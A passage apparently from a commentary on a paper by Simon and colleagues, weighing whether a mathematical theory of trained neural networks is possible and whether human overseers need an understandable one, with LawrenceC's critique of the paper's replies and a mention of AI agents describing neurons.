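These examples are better evidence that mathematics is useful in general than that a theory of trained networks is possible. Cryptographers can choose a system because its structure lets them prove things about it. Developers of neural networks choose the architecture and the training rule, but training produces the algorithm, and nobody selects it for being easy to analyse. Verification is also difficult because proving that a model never gives harmful advice requires a mathematical definition of harmful advice, which is likely to be even harder to find than a definition of a dog in terms of pixels. Mathematicians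 may therefore be especially useful for finding good definitions, such as what a feature is or when two representations are similar.

AI systems might also develop the theory themselves, which could make human work on it pointless. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI working alone. They add that unless people trust AI systems to oversee themselves, human overseers will need a theory they can understand.

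LawrenceC considers this the weakest of the paper's answers, mainly because of doubts about how useful present theory is. The second reply is a forecast about a fast-changing technology and could soon be wrong. The third reply would hold even if AI did all the research, because a correct theory that no person could follow would not help people oversee AI. But it only gives a reason to want an understandable theory, without providing evidence that one exists.

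AI already does some of the descriptive work. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents described the neurons. But people still have to judge whether the tests of such descriptions are hard enough to show that the descriptions are right.
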